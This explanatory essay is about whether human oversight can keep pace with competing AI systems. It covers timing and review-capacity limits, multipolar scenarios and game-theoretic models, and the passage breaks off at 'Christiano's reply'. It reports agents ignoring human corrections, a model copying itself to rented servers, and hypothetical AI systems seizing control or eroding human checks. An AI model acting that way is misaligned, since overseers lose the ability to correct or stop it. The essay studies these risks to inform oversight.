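# Competing Advanced AI Systems and Whether Human Oversight Can Keep Pace

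## What it means to oversee several fast AI systems

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, understand what it does, and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied similar work for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where people supervise machines that mostly run themselves. Oversight may become harder with AI because rival companies and states may each run their own systems, which would act at the same time and affect one another. These systems may also act at machine speed, taking consequential actions faster than a person can read, judge and respond to them. The question is whether people could still notice a problem, understand it and stop it in time.

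Advanced AI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. An AI agent, which need not be this capable, is a system that plans and takes actions through software tools over many steps with little detailed instruction. Such agents are already common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, produces a next step towards the goal. Software around the model carries out the step, for instance by changing a file or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces another step. The report uses "plan" to mean producing outputs that we would associate with planning if a person produced them, without implying understanding or intent.

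*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. After a month the shop had lost money. The loss was trivial, but it came from a series of small actions, and an inspector looking at any one of them might have seen little to worry about.

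Automated systems can produce stranger results when they respond to each other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose repricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of a book above 23 million dollars. No advanced AI was involved, and neither seller wanted a price so high that nobody would buy the book.

In a multipolar scenario, several advanced AI systems, or the groups that run them, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar scenario, one system, or the group that runs it, can dictate to all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of a world order, which could be an AI system, a world government, or a set of norms with effective means of enforcement. The distinction between multipolar and unipolar scenarios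 matters for oversight because the operators of a single dominant system could in principle halt everything that matters by halting that system, whereas each operator of several competing systems can halt only its own.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a company may have appointed a supervisor, trained her and given her a screen to watch, and still have no effective oversight if the harms would have been the same without her. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a supervisor needs usable evidence, enough time to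 weigh it, and both the authority and the practical ability to change what happens in order to have real control.

People can exercise judgement over an AI agent at different points. Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices. If a clerk must approve each payment before it leaves the account, the clerk is in the loop. If payments go out automatically while the clerk watches and can freeze the account, the clerk is on the loop. The firm may also set in advance a circuit breaker, which is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. For example, all payments might stop when the day's total passes a set amount. Finally, an auditor may find wrong payments the next month and reclaim them, which is correction afterwards.

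Each arrangement has its own weak point. With the clerk in the loop, the payment waits for the clerk, who can always stop it in time, but the firm gives up the agent's speed. With the clerk on the loop, the firm keeps that speed, but the clerk may be too late to stop a payment. A circuit breaker is as fast as the agent, but only if somebody foresaw what to measure. Correction afterwards doesn't require speed, but it works only if people can reverse the harm.

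### Three timescales

Oversight may fail on very different timescales. Single actions, such as a payment or a software change, take milliseconds to hours. An organisation's decisions, such as which agents to deploy and what permissions to give them, take days to months. Laws and institutions change over years.

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between layers of oversight. In their example of real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer notices over many patients that the system's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. These layers match the three timescales only loosely, since a compliance officer may act within weeks, but the radiologist and the designer clearly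 have different evidence and different means of acting on it.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the slowest timescale. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Its obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. In the meantime, AI agents came into wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on assumptions that hold less well for agents, such as the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

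Whether people control an AI system at one timescale does not settle whether they control it at another. Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, point out that a loss of control at a lower level need not bring a loss at a higher one. Even if nobody can follow an agent's actions one by one, a board may still be able to withdraw the agent next month, or a parliament may be able to forbid its use. Control at one timescale also does not guarantee control at another. A parliament with full power to legislate may be unable to help with a fault that lasts only an hour. A firm whose clerks approve every payment correctly may still, over a year, let its agents determine what the firm buys and from whom.

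Within a single AI company, human involvement can differ widely between levels. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, distinguish between carrying out AI research, reviewing it and deciding its direction. From public evidence, they judge that the leading companies are close to handing execution over to agents entirely, and that people now review only selected cases. Senior staff still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand those decisions to agents too, but they argue for this forecast separately, and the figures for execution do not establish it.

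### The timing condition

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which can fail because it turns too slowly. Their example is a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year: however powerful the heating, it will not keep the room warm. For human oversight it is useful to count understanding as a step of its own. The timing condition is then:

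time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which nobody can undo the harm.

The steps come apart in practice. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Chin and colleagues note, but had failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path. Detection came before the impact and understanding did not. (The failure was here in the machine's own loop, but a human supervisor goes through the same steps.)

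Reid and colleagues describe another case, in which people understood the problem but their action was ineffective. It took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. Four agents were organising an event in 2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days. People repeatedly told them that there was no list, but they kept looking, and each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stepped in to end it. "Time to act" should therefore be measured up to when the activity stops, not when someone gives the order. The same applies when agents start other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that unless the shutdown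 passes down the chain, the helpers may continue to run after their supervisor has stopped.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a faulty agent corrupts one customer's account and the number of corrupted accounts then doubles every 5 minutes. The staff need 10 minutes to notice, 10 to understand what is happening, 5 to decide what to do and 5 to shut the agent down. The number doubles six times in those 30 minutes, so 64 accounts are corrupted by the time the agent stops. A stop button that worked instantly would save the last 5 minutes and leave 32 accounts corrupted. If the staff took an hour instead of 30 minutes, 4,096 accounts would be corrupted.

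Whether 64 accounts are too many depends on the window. Suppose the firm can restore at most 100 accounts from its backups. If the fault doubles every 5 minutes, it reaches 100 accounts after 5 × log₂(100) minutes, or about 33, and the staff are in time with three minutes to spare. If it doubles every 4 minutes instead, the window shrinks to about 27 minutes, and the staff, working just as well as before, are too late. A modest increase in the machines' speed can thus make adequate oversight inadequate.

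The window can also close abruptly, which is where having several operators matters most. Once an agent has committed to a transaction with another organisation, or has sent it data, its own operator cannot reverse the step alone. Recourse then "runs at human or legal speed", as Reid and colleagues put it. If the faulty agent in the example passes its corrupted records to another firm's agent after 10 minutes, the first firm has only those 10 minutes to contain the fault by itself, regardless of its backups.

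### The volume condition

Overseers may be quick enough to review any single action and still have too many to review. Chin and colleagues give the example of a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. The volume condition requires that the number of actions needing review in a given time not exceed review capacity, the number that the available people can examine properly in that time.

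In another invented example, a company runs 200 agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 6,000. If a proper review takes 2 minutes, each hour's actions require 12,000 minutes of work, or 200 people reviewing without a break, one for every agent. The company can reduce the load by exempting some actions from human review, and Reid and colleagues suggest leaving reversible, low-risk actions to automated rules. If three quarters of the 6,000 actions were of that kind, 50 reviewers would be enough, provided that the company had sorted the actions correctly.

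Random sampling needs even fewer reviewers. A 1% sample of the 6,000 actions is 60 an hour, which 2 people can review. But if one action each hour is harmful, they will catch one only about every 100 hours on average, even if they recognise every harmful action they see. The chance that they catch any in 24 hours is about 21%. Over a long enough period, the company may learn roughly how often its agents go wrong, which is worth knowing, but this kind of sampling is close to useless for stopping particular harms.

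A shortage of reviewers soon causes delays. Suppose the company employs 180 reviewers, a tenth fewer than the 200 it needs. They complete 5,400 reviews an hour, but the queue grows by 600 an hour. After eight hours, 4,800 actions are waiting, and the latest arrival will wait about 53 minutes. If the agents must have approval before they act, they sit idle for that time, and somebody will presumably propose that they should not have to wait. If they act without approval, a fault that doubles every 5 minutes will have spread to about 1,600 accounts before a reviewer opens the file. Two minutes per review may also be optimistic when several agents share a task because, as Reid and colleagues observe, no single log then holds the whole chain of reasoning and the reviewer has to piece it together. Reviewers' capacity also changes over a shift or a career. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*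 (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

According to Anthropic figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flagged only one or two of every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people reviewed about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

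AI overseers, which are AI systems that check other AI systems, select the 50 transcripts that people read. Because the sample is not random, that percentage is not the chance of catching a harmful action. If an AI overseer at the invented company included the harmful action in its 60 hourly selections four times in five, the same two reviewers would see it in 80 hours out of 100, compared with one under random sampling. But if the overseer always missed a certain kind of harm, the reviewers would never see that kind and could not tell from their queue that it was missing. The Anthropic figures therefore establish that people do not review most of what the agents do. How much harm goes undetected depends on how well the overseers select cases, which a count of transcripts does not measure.

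Institutions can also review only so much. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. No AI system has to seize anything for this to happen. Judges and editors keep all their formal powers but can no longer use them with proper care on each case.

### Four views of what follows

Few dispute that both conditions are hard to meet at machine speed, but writers disagree about what this means for a world of rival systems. Some argue that competition removes human checks, since firms and states that wait for people fall behind those that do not. Others argue that people still have time because businesses and public bodies adopt AI slowly, however fast the systems run. A third view is that designers and lawmakers can build oversight into rules and machines, which then act at the speed of the agents they supervise. A fourth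 is that people can keep control only if companies and governments limit the pace of AI itself.

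## Worlds with several advanced AI systems, and whether they would last

Proponents of the four views mostly assume that rival AI systems will keep competing. Writers have imagined that world in very different ways, and some expect it to end with one power in charge. The differences matter for oversight because people decide different things in each version, and in some they decide very little.

### Wages and copies

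Much of the chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about economics. If machines that can do nearly all human work arrive quickly, and governments protect property but otherwise regulate little, a person's wage cannot stay far above the price of a machine that does the same job. If a program does a bookkeeper's yearly work for $500, no firm has a reason to pay a human bookkeeper much more, and in most countries nobody can live on $500 a year. People who own capital may still do very well because the economy as a whole grows, but those who own none depend on capital owners or the state.

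Competition also lowers what machine workers earn. A human population takes decades to grow, but an owner can copy a program as soon as there is hardware to run it. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, owners profit from making more, and the extra copies push earnings down. If a copy costs $400 a year to run and earns $500, copying continues until each copy earns about $400. This is Malthus's argument that a population grows until income falls to subsistence, applied to software. The competitors are the owners of capital and perhaps, later, machines that act for themselves. People make the decisions, as owners and voters, for as long as property rights and governments survive.

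The economist Robin Hanson worked out one such economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. They compete for work, their wages fall close to the cost of running them, and most are copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so if a person took eight hours to make a decision, almost a year would pass for the ems waiting for it. Humans live on their investments, comfortably in Hanson's telling, while ems do nearly all the work and run the cities where it happens.

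Bostrom doubts that a multipolar world would stay that way. A later technological leap might give one power the decisive lead that the first leap did not. Groups of copies with the same goals might also outgrow any human organisation, because their members would not need to guard against one another. Or the powers might unite by treaty, forming a singleton without conquest.

### Services and patchworks

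In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), summarise his view as saying that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to a particular task, than from one all-purpose agent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, describes a service as delivering a particular result with given resources and time. Designing a new service is also a task that services can do, so the collection can come to cover almost everything without any one system having general goals of its own. Providers compete for customers. People choose which services to order and what to do with the results, so they have far more to decide than Hanson's investors do.

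Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people can routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as patchwork AGI, in which many narrower agents are general only together. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

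Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour this outcome. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and the software built around an agent for one field tends to make it worse at others. Shared communication protocols let these specialised agents find one another. The hypothesis also rests on the weaknesses of single models. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models' time horizon on software tasks, the length of task measured in skilled human working time, was under 3 hours. By May 2026, the research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, for tasks it completes half the time. Better single systems weaken the case that general ability must come from a patchwork, but they do not affect the argument from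 cost.

In this economy, people mainly orchestrate the agents and verify their work. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version in which a collective of agents sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks. People would still be in the loop in the sense that the work could not finish without them, but they would have no control over it.

Such a system might also have no clear date of arrival. General ability could build up slowly as agents acquire skills, or jump when somebody introduces an agent that coordinates the others better. A test of any single agent would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognise it at once, and they propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Without such monitoring, overseers would fail at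 the first step of the timing condition, because they would have no signal to detect.

### Five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Each scenario has two endings, and none is meant as a prediction. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it (Centre for Future Generations, *The future of AI*).

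| Scenario | Who competes, and for what | Where people still decide | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many firms and open-source groups, for users of helpful but limited tools | Almost everywhere; doctors cross-check AI diagnoses | Cheap and widely shared AI, or waves of automated hacking |
| Big AI | Three American companies with about 85% of the market, for users and their data | People set the agents' objectives and oversee critical decisions | Agents do about 40% of cognitive work in the US by 2029, or the companies bend governments by threatening to withdraw service |
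| Diplomacy | American and Chinese companies, for markets, under governments that also compete | Officials and heads of state can hold back releases | A treaty licenses advanced AI, or a pause on releases gives way to rivalry |
| Arms Race | The US and China, for military advantage | In wargames, commanders approve what AI systems have planned | War with retaliation within seconds, or three blocs that inspect one another |
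| Take-off | An American and a Chinese company, each with state backing, for AI supremacy | By 2030, leaders of organisations mostly approve AI recommendations | AI systems run a prosperous world, or they seize control of it |

In Take-off, the two leading companies stay close rivals, and second-tier firms also develop superintelligent models. This competition doesn't keep people in charge. Managers who once overruled the systems stop doing so because the systems are nearly always right. Several powers can therefore limit one another even when the people inside each one do little to oversee its AI systems.

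The ending in which AI systems seize control also shows how a multipolar world might come to an end. The systems turn out to have different goals, and for months they avoid open conflict because each fears mutual destruction. They then agree to build a single successor that will pursue a weighted compromise between their aims. This is Bostrom's union by treaty, agreed between AI systems without consulting anyone else. It is the only one of the ten endings in which a single AI system rules. Özcan and colleagues chose their scenarios to cover a wide range of futures, so this count is not evidence of how likely the outcome is.

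### What decides between one power and several

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the question to a comparison of times. They imagine two AI systems that both seek power. The first would like to disable the second for good before it can interfere, and needs an attack time, AT, to plan and carry this out. The second begins its development later by a lag time, LT, and needs a defence time, DT, to protect itself. The first system wins, and the world becomes unipolar, exactly when

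AT < LT + DT

The model assumes that both systems take equally long to become dangerous, so that time cancels out. The inequality favours the attacker because a defender that works just as fast still has to make up the lag.

In one of their examples, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. Lag and defence together take 101 units, so the attacker succeeds by one unit. If computing power is scarce, so that attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack needs 150 units while lag and defence together take 126, and the second system survives. Scarcity helps the second system because it lengthens the attack and the defence but not the lag.

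When the times are uncertain, the model gives a probability. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, and only a small spread around each, one power is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of one power is about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrations, and nobody knows the real values, but the model can show which facts would matter.

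**Attack and defence.** Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attack is faster than defence, based on an argument from computer security. Suppose a system has 20 hidden flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one at random. The defender repairs the flaw it finds, but in 19 cases out of 20 the attacker has found a different one. If the defender has the resources to find and repair 19 of the 20, the odds reverse. Attack may therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, but lose it when both invest heavily.

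**Margin and speed.** The significance of a lead measured in months depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single number that doubles every 12 months for both rivals. A leader who is 3 months ahead is then about 19% more capable. If AI systems take over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same 3-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. That ratio stays at eight if both keep the same pace, grows if the leader improves faster, and shrinks if further improvements become harder to find. Development time cancels out of the inequality, but self-improvement can still decide the outcome because a system eight times as capable may need far less time to attack.

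Rivals catch up with a leader sooner when its methods spread to them. In Özcan and colleagues' scenarios, companies hire away one another's researchers, Chinese agents steal an American company's models, and firms publish model weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Hardware spreads less easily. In Big AI, methods spread among American companies, but Chinese developers cannot get enough advanced chips, so training runs that take weeks in the US take them months.

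**The wish to attack.** A leader that could win may still prefer not to attack. Suppose it values a successful attack at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it puts its chance of success above 60%. If trade with its rival raises the value of peace to 90, that threshold rises to 90%. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that changing these calculations, for instance by making a failed attack worse for the attacker, may be more feasible than trying to alter the times directly.

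The basic model has only one round, so a "multipolar" result means that the first attack failed, and the model does not cover what happens afterward. If there were a 5% chance each year that some power gains permanent dominance, the chance that several powers remain after 20 years would be about 36%. At 1% a year, it would be about 82%. A multipolar world is therefore likely to last only if the risk stays low throughout, because a single success would end it permanently. The model also leaves out bargaining, which might prevent the attack or, as in the Take-off ending, produce a singleton without an attack.

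It also assumes that we can count the actors. A thousand copies of one model might be a thousand competitors or a single one. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can pursue aims that none of their members has, and note that copies of one base model may work together with less conflict than people do. In the Diplomacy scenario, a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers. The copies share a memory and work towards the same goal, so for most purposes they are one actor. If rival firms run the same model on opposite sides of a negotiation, the two copies have different instructions and at least appear to be two actors.

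For oversight, it helps to ask separately who gives the copies their aims and who can stop them. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, even if those customers compete with each other, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights.

### What today's close race can and cannot show

Several companies now build leading AI systems, and none is so far ahead that its rivals have given up. This is some evidence for a multipolar future, because it suggests that methods have spread quickly so far and that a company with enough money can build a system close to the best. But people who expect a single winner also expect a close race beforehand, so the current race is not enough to decide between the two forecasts.

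Outsiders may also misjudge the race, because they mostly see what companies release. In Take-off, the leading American company stops releasing its best model and uses it for research. The model it later releases amazes the public but is already five months out of date. A public ranking would show a near tie while the company's actual lead grew. Özcan and colleagues invented these events, but real companies have the same incentive, because computing power used to serve customers is not available for experiments.

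Even a correctly measured lag would describe only the present rate of progress. As the doubling example shows, rivals could stay 3 months apart while the capability gap between them grew from slight to overwhelming. Markets can also consolidate without a leap in technology. In Big AI, three companies are nearly level in 2025, with two more close behind. By 2027, mergers, the cost of computing and control of distribution have left three companies with most of the world market, and investors no longer believe a newcomer could catch up.

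### Which world would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor a world with several powers. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. In a unipolar world, there is a 10% chance that the one dominant system is aligned. In a world with a large population of superintelligences, about a tenth of them will be aligned. People might survive with the help of that tenth, or as junior members of a coalition, much as small states sometimes have influence through alliances.

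Whether several AI systems are safer than one depends on how much a single aligned or misaligned system can do. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, going from one system to ten raises the chance that at least one is aligned from 10% to about 65%. It also raises the chance that at least one is misaligned from 90% to near certainty. If aligned systems can contain the others, the first increase matters more and having several systems is safer. If a single hostile system can do irreparable damage before anyone responds, the second matters more. The desirable number of systems therefore depends partly on the balance between attack and defence, which also affects how many there will be.

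*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives further reasons to fear a single power, even if its AI did exactly as told. The organisation in control could permanently impose its values on everyone. It would attract ruthless people, because there would be no greater power to win. If it suffered an accident or a theft, there would be no equal power to offset the damage, and a deceptive AI system would face fewer independent testers than it would among competitors. The Foresight Institute funds decentralised AI projects, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the essay also sets out the opposite case. Several powers may spread the means of making biological weapons and mounting cyberattacks, live in constant fear that one of them will attempt a takeover, or get stuck in arrangements that each dislikes but none can leave on its own.

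Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that lasting conflict could kill human bystanders even if many of the AI systems were aligned. They admit that if such conflict is likely enough, gambling on one system could be safer. Much therefore depends on whether rivals can make and keep agreements. In the Arms Race scenario, the US refuses a pause on military AI because it cannot verify Chinese compliance. In the more peaceful of the two endings, the powers accept auditors at their main data centres, but each suspects the other of hiding others.

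Comparing a world with one dominant power to a world with several also leaves out the risks of moving from one to the other. Several powers already have weapons that could destroy a civilisation, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that one of them might strike first just because it expects a takeover. In the Arms Race scenario, for example, China's president acts against Taiwan after projections suggest that the US could have superhuman AI before 2029. The safety case for a single power therefore has to count the risk of trying to establish one, including the risk from attempts that fail.

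### Rivals that fail together

The case for several powers assumes that they are really different. If ten systems come from the same base model, or from models trained in much the same way, their chances of being aligned are not independent. In the extreme case, either all ten are aligned or none is, and the chance of having at least one aligned system falls from 65% back to 10%.

There is evidence of such similarity, but it concerns ordinary mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports on a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a test question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted across different companies and designs. Some of the agreement may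 arise because certain wrong answers seem plausible to people and models alike. Answering test questions is also very different from behaving strategically. The study does not show that models from rival companies would turn against people together, but it does undermine the assumption that models from different suppliers make independent judgements.

That assumption matters wherever one AI system checks another. Suppose each of two AI overseers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, both miss 5%. The two cases look alike from the outside because the overseers usually agree in both. Gradient Institute therefore advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, and adding different kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules.

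Across a whole economy, a flaw shared by competing AI systems can recreate the single point of failure that having several powers was supposed to remove. Banks, hospitals and ministries might buy from different suppliers and still go wrong on the same day for the same reason. Each operator can halt only its own systems, so all of them would have to recognise the fault and act within the same intervention window, and each would know that it might lose customers to a competitor that kept running.

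## The view that competition removes human checks

A firm that slows its AI system down so that people can check it may lose customers to its competitors. Some writers conclude that competition will remove human checks even if nobody wants that outcome, because organisations respond to incentives.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument's first premise is that human checks take time. Suppose two freight brokers use AI agents that can each produce a price quote for a shipper in five seconds. One broker has a clerk approve every quote, which takes ten minutes on average, and the other does not. If shippers accept the first reasonable offer, the second broker gets most of the business, even if its quotes are slightly worse.

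The next premise is that firms gain by dropping their checks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI systems that act autonomously and adapt while in use will have competitive advantages over systems with humans in the loop. This will not hold for every task, because some checks save more than they cost by preventing mistakes. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches every error, and each error costs the firm $500. Reviewing every action then saves money if the agent errs more than once in 250 actions. An agent like Anthropic's shopkeeper, which sold metal cubes below cost, needs a supervisor for commercial reasons alone.

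As agents improve, their error rate may fall below that threshold, and the firm then saves money by dropping the review. But if each error also does $5,000 of damage to outsiders, the review is worth its cost to society until the error rate falls to one in 2,750. When the error rate is between these two thresholds, the firm profits from dropping a review that is still worth its cost to society.

The view also depends on firms that keep human checks losing ground to those that drop them, and a small handicap may take a long time to matter. If two firms start at the same size and the careful one grows by 10% a year while its rival grows by 12%, the careful firm is still about 70% as large as the rival after 20 years. For competition to drive it out, something has to magnify the difference, such as customers all choosing the fastest supplier or investors abandoning the slower firm.

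The last premise is that firms cannot solve the problem together. Even if all of them would rather keep their checks, any firm that was the only one to keep them would fall behind its competitors.

### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how that can happen. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop human checks. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

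| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by dropping. Dropping is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop their checks and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Understanding the problem does not solve it, since each firm still does better by dropping its checks.

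The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose that dropping checks leads to accidents that reduce the responsible firm's payoff by 1.5. Against a rival that keeps its checks, a firm then gets 2.5 if it drops its own and 3 if it keeps them. Against a rival that drops its checks, it gets 0.5 if it does the same and 1 if it doesn't. Both firms therefore keep their checks. A fine of more than 1 would have the same effect if no firm could evade it. Accidents that harmed only other people would not change the firms' payoffs, so both firms would still drop their checks.

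Other changes help less. If the reward for undercutting a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay as in the table, each firm does best to copy what it expects the other to do, so A should keep its checks only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep its own. If instead some customers will pay for careful work, so that a careful firm gets 2.5 rather than 1 against a careless rival, the market can settle with one careful firm and one careless one.

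Repeated play can also give firms a reason to keep their checks. Suppose the firms play every year, and if one drops its checks, the other responds by dropping its own for good. A firm that drops its checks then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It does better to keep them if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. If the other firm takes two years to notice, that threshold rises from 50% to about 71%. Detection could realistically be slow, because outsiders cannot easily see how carefully a company reviews its agents' work.

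### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition of this kind ends in human extinction. A new algorithm combines language processing with planning, and rival software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle some conflicts for them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives.

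In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms negotiate faster and begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form the "production web", a network of companies that can run without any outside input. One company develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are now too slow for them, and auditors lose the paper trail that ordinary payments left.

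People notice that something is wrong. Board members worry that they can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or only appease it. But the companies sell goods very cheaply, and antitrust law judges harm largely by whether consumers are worse off, so nobody can build a case against them. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water, oxygen and other resources that people need but machines do not. In terms of the timing condition, people detect the problem early but understand it only after the intervention window has closed.

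Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries attract business with looser rules and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year, and most people are delighted.

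Critch calls their common feature a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Correcting or closing one company would not end that pressure, because others would take its place. Critch therefore wants both work on individual AI systems and measures to reduce the pressure itself.

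Another of his stories concerns two countries that deter each other with systems for detecting attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate against any perceived attack. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone in both. The second version has a human in the loop, but the orders leave that person nothing to decide. Competition can thus remove a check while the person who was supposed to provide it stays in place. (Orders do not always settle the matter. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false, and he was right.)

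These stories show that the outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is. One reader objected that nearly all of them assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may refuse to deal with machines. Changing the details of the stories shows that the order in which jobs disappear makes little difference, but it does not answer this objection, because every version of the production web relies on the same assumption.

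### The board that stops checking in

In the discussion under his post, Critch described how this might happen inside one company. A board appoints an automated chief executive, which at first meets regularly with the members to check that its decisions match their wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells it to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it. Critch pointed to antitrust law, which limits what competing companies may agree on.

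The executive obeys its board throughout. To explain why fewer meetings would still be dangerous, Critch treated alignment, here how fully a system does what its owners want, as a number that can be close to 1 without reaching it. One to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, effectively zero. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the board's intentions and the losses multiply, about 90% remains after 1,000 decisions, 37% after 10,000, and less than 0.005% after 100,000.

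The calculation assumes that every loss carries over to the next decision and that nobody corrects it. If the board met the executive after every 1,000 decisions and fully repaired the drift, the figure would never fall below 90%. This is why the meetings matter so much in Critch's account. A system that noticed its own errors and asked for guidance would also avoid the decline, but the calculation doesn't show whether real systems would do this or drift.

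### Christiano's reply

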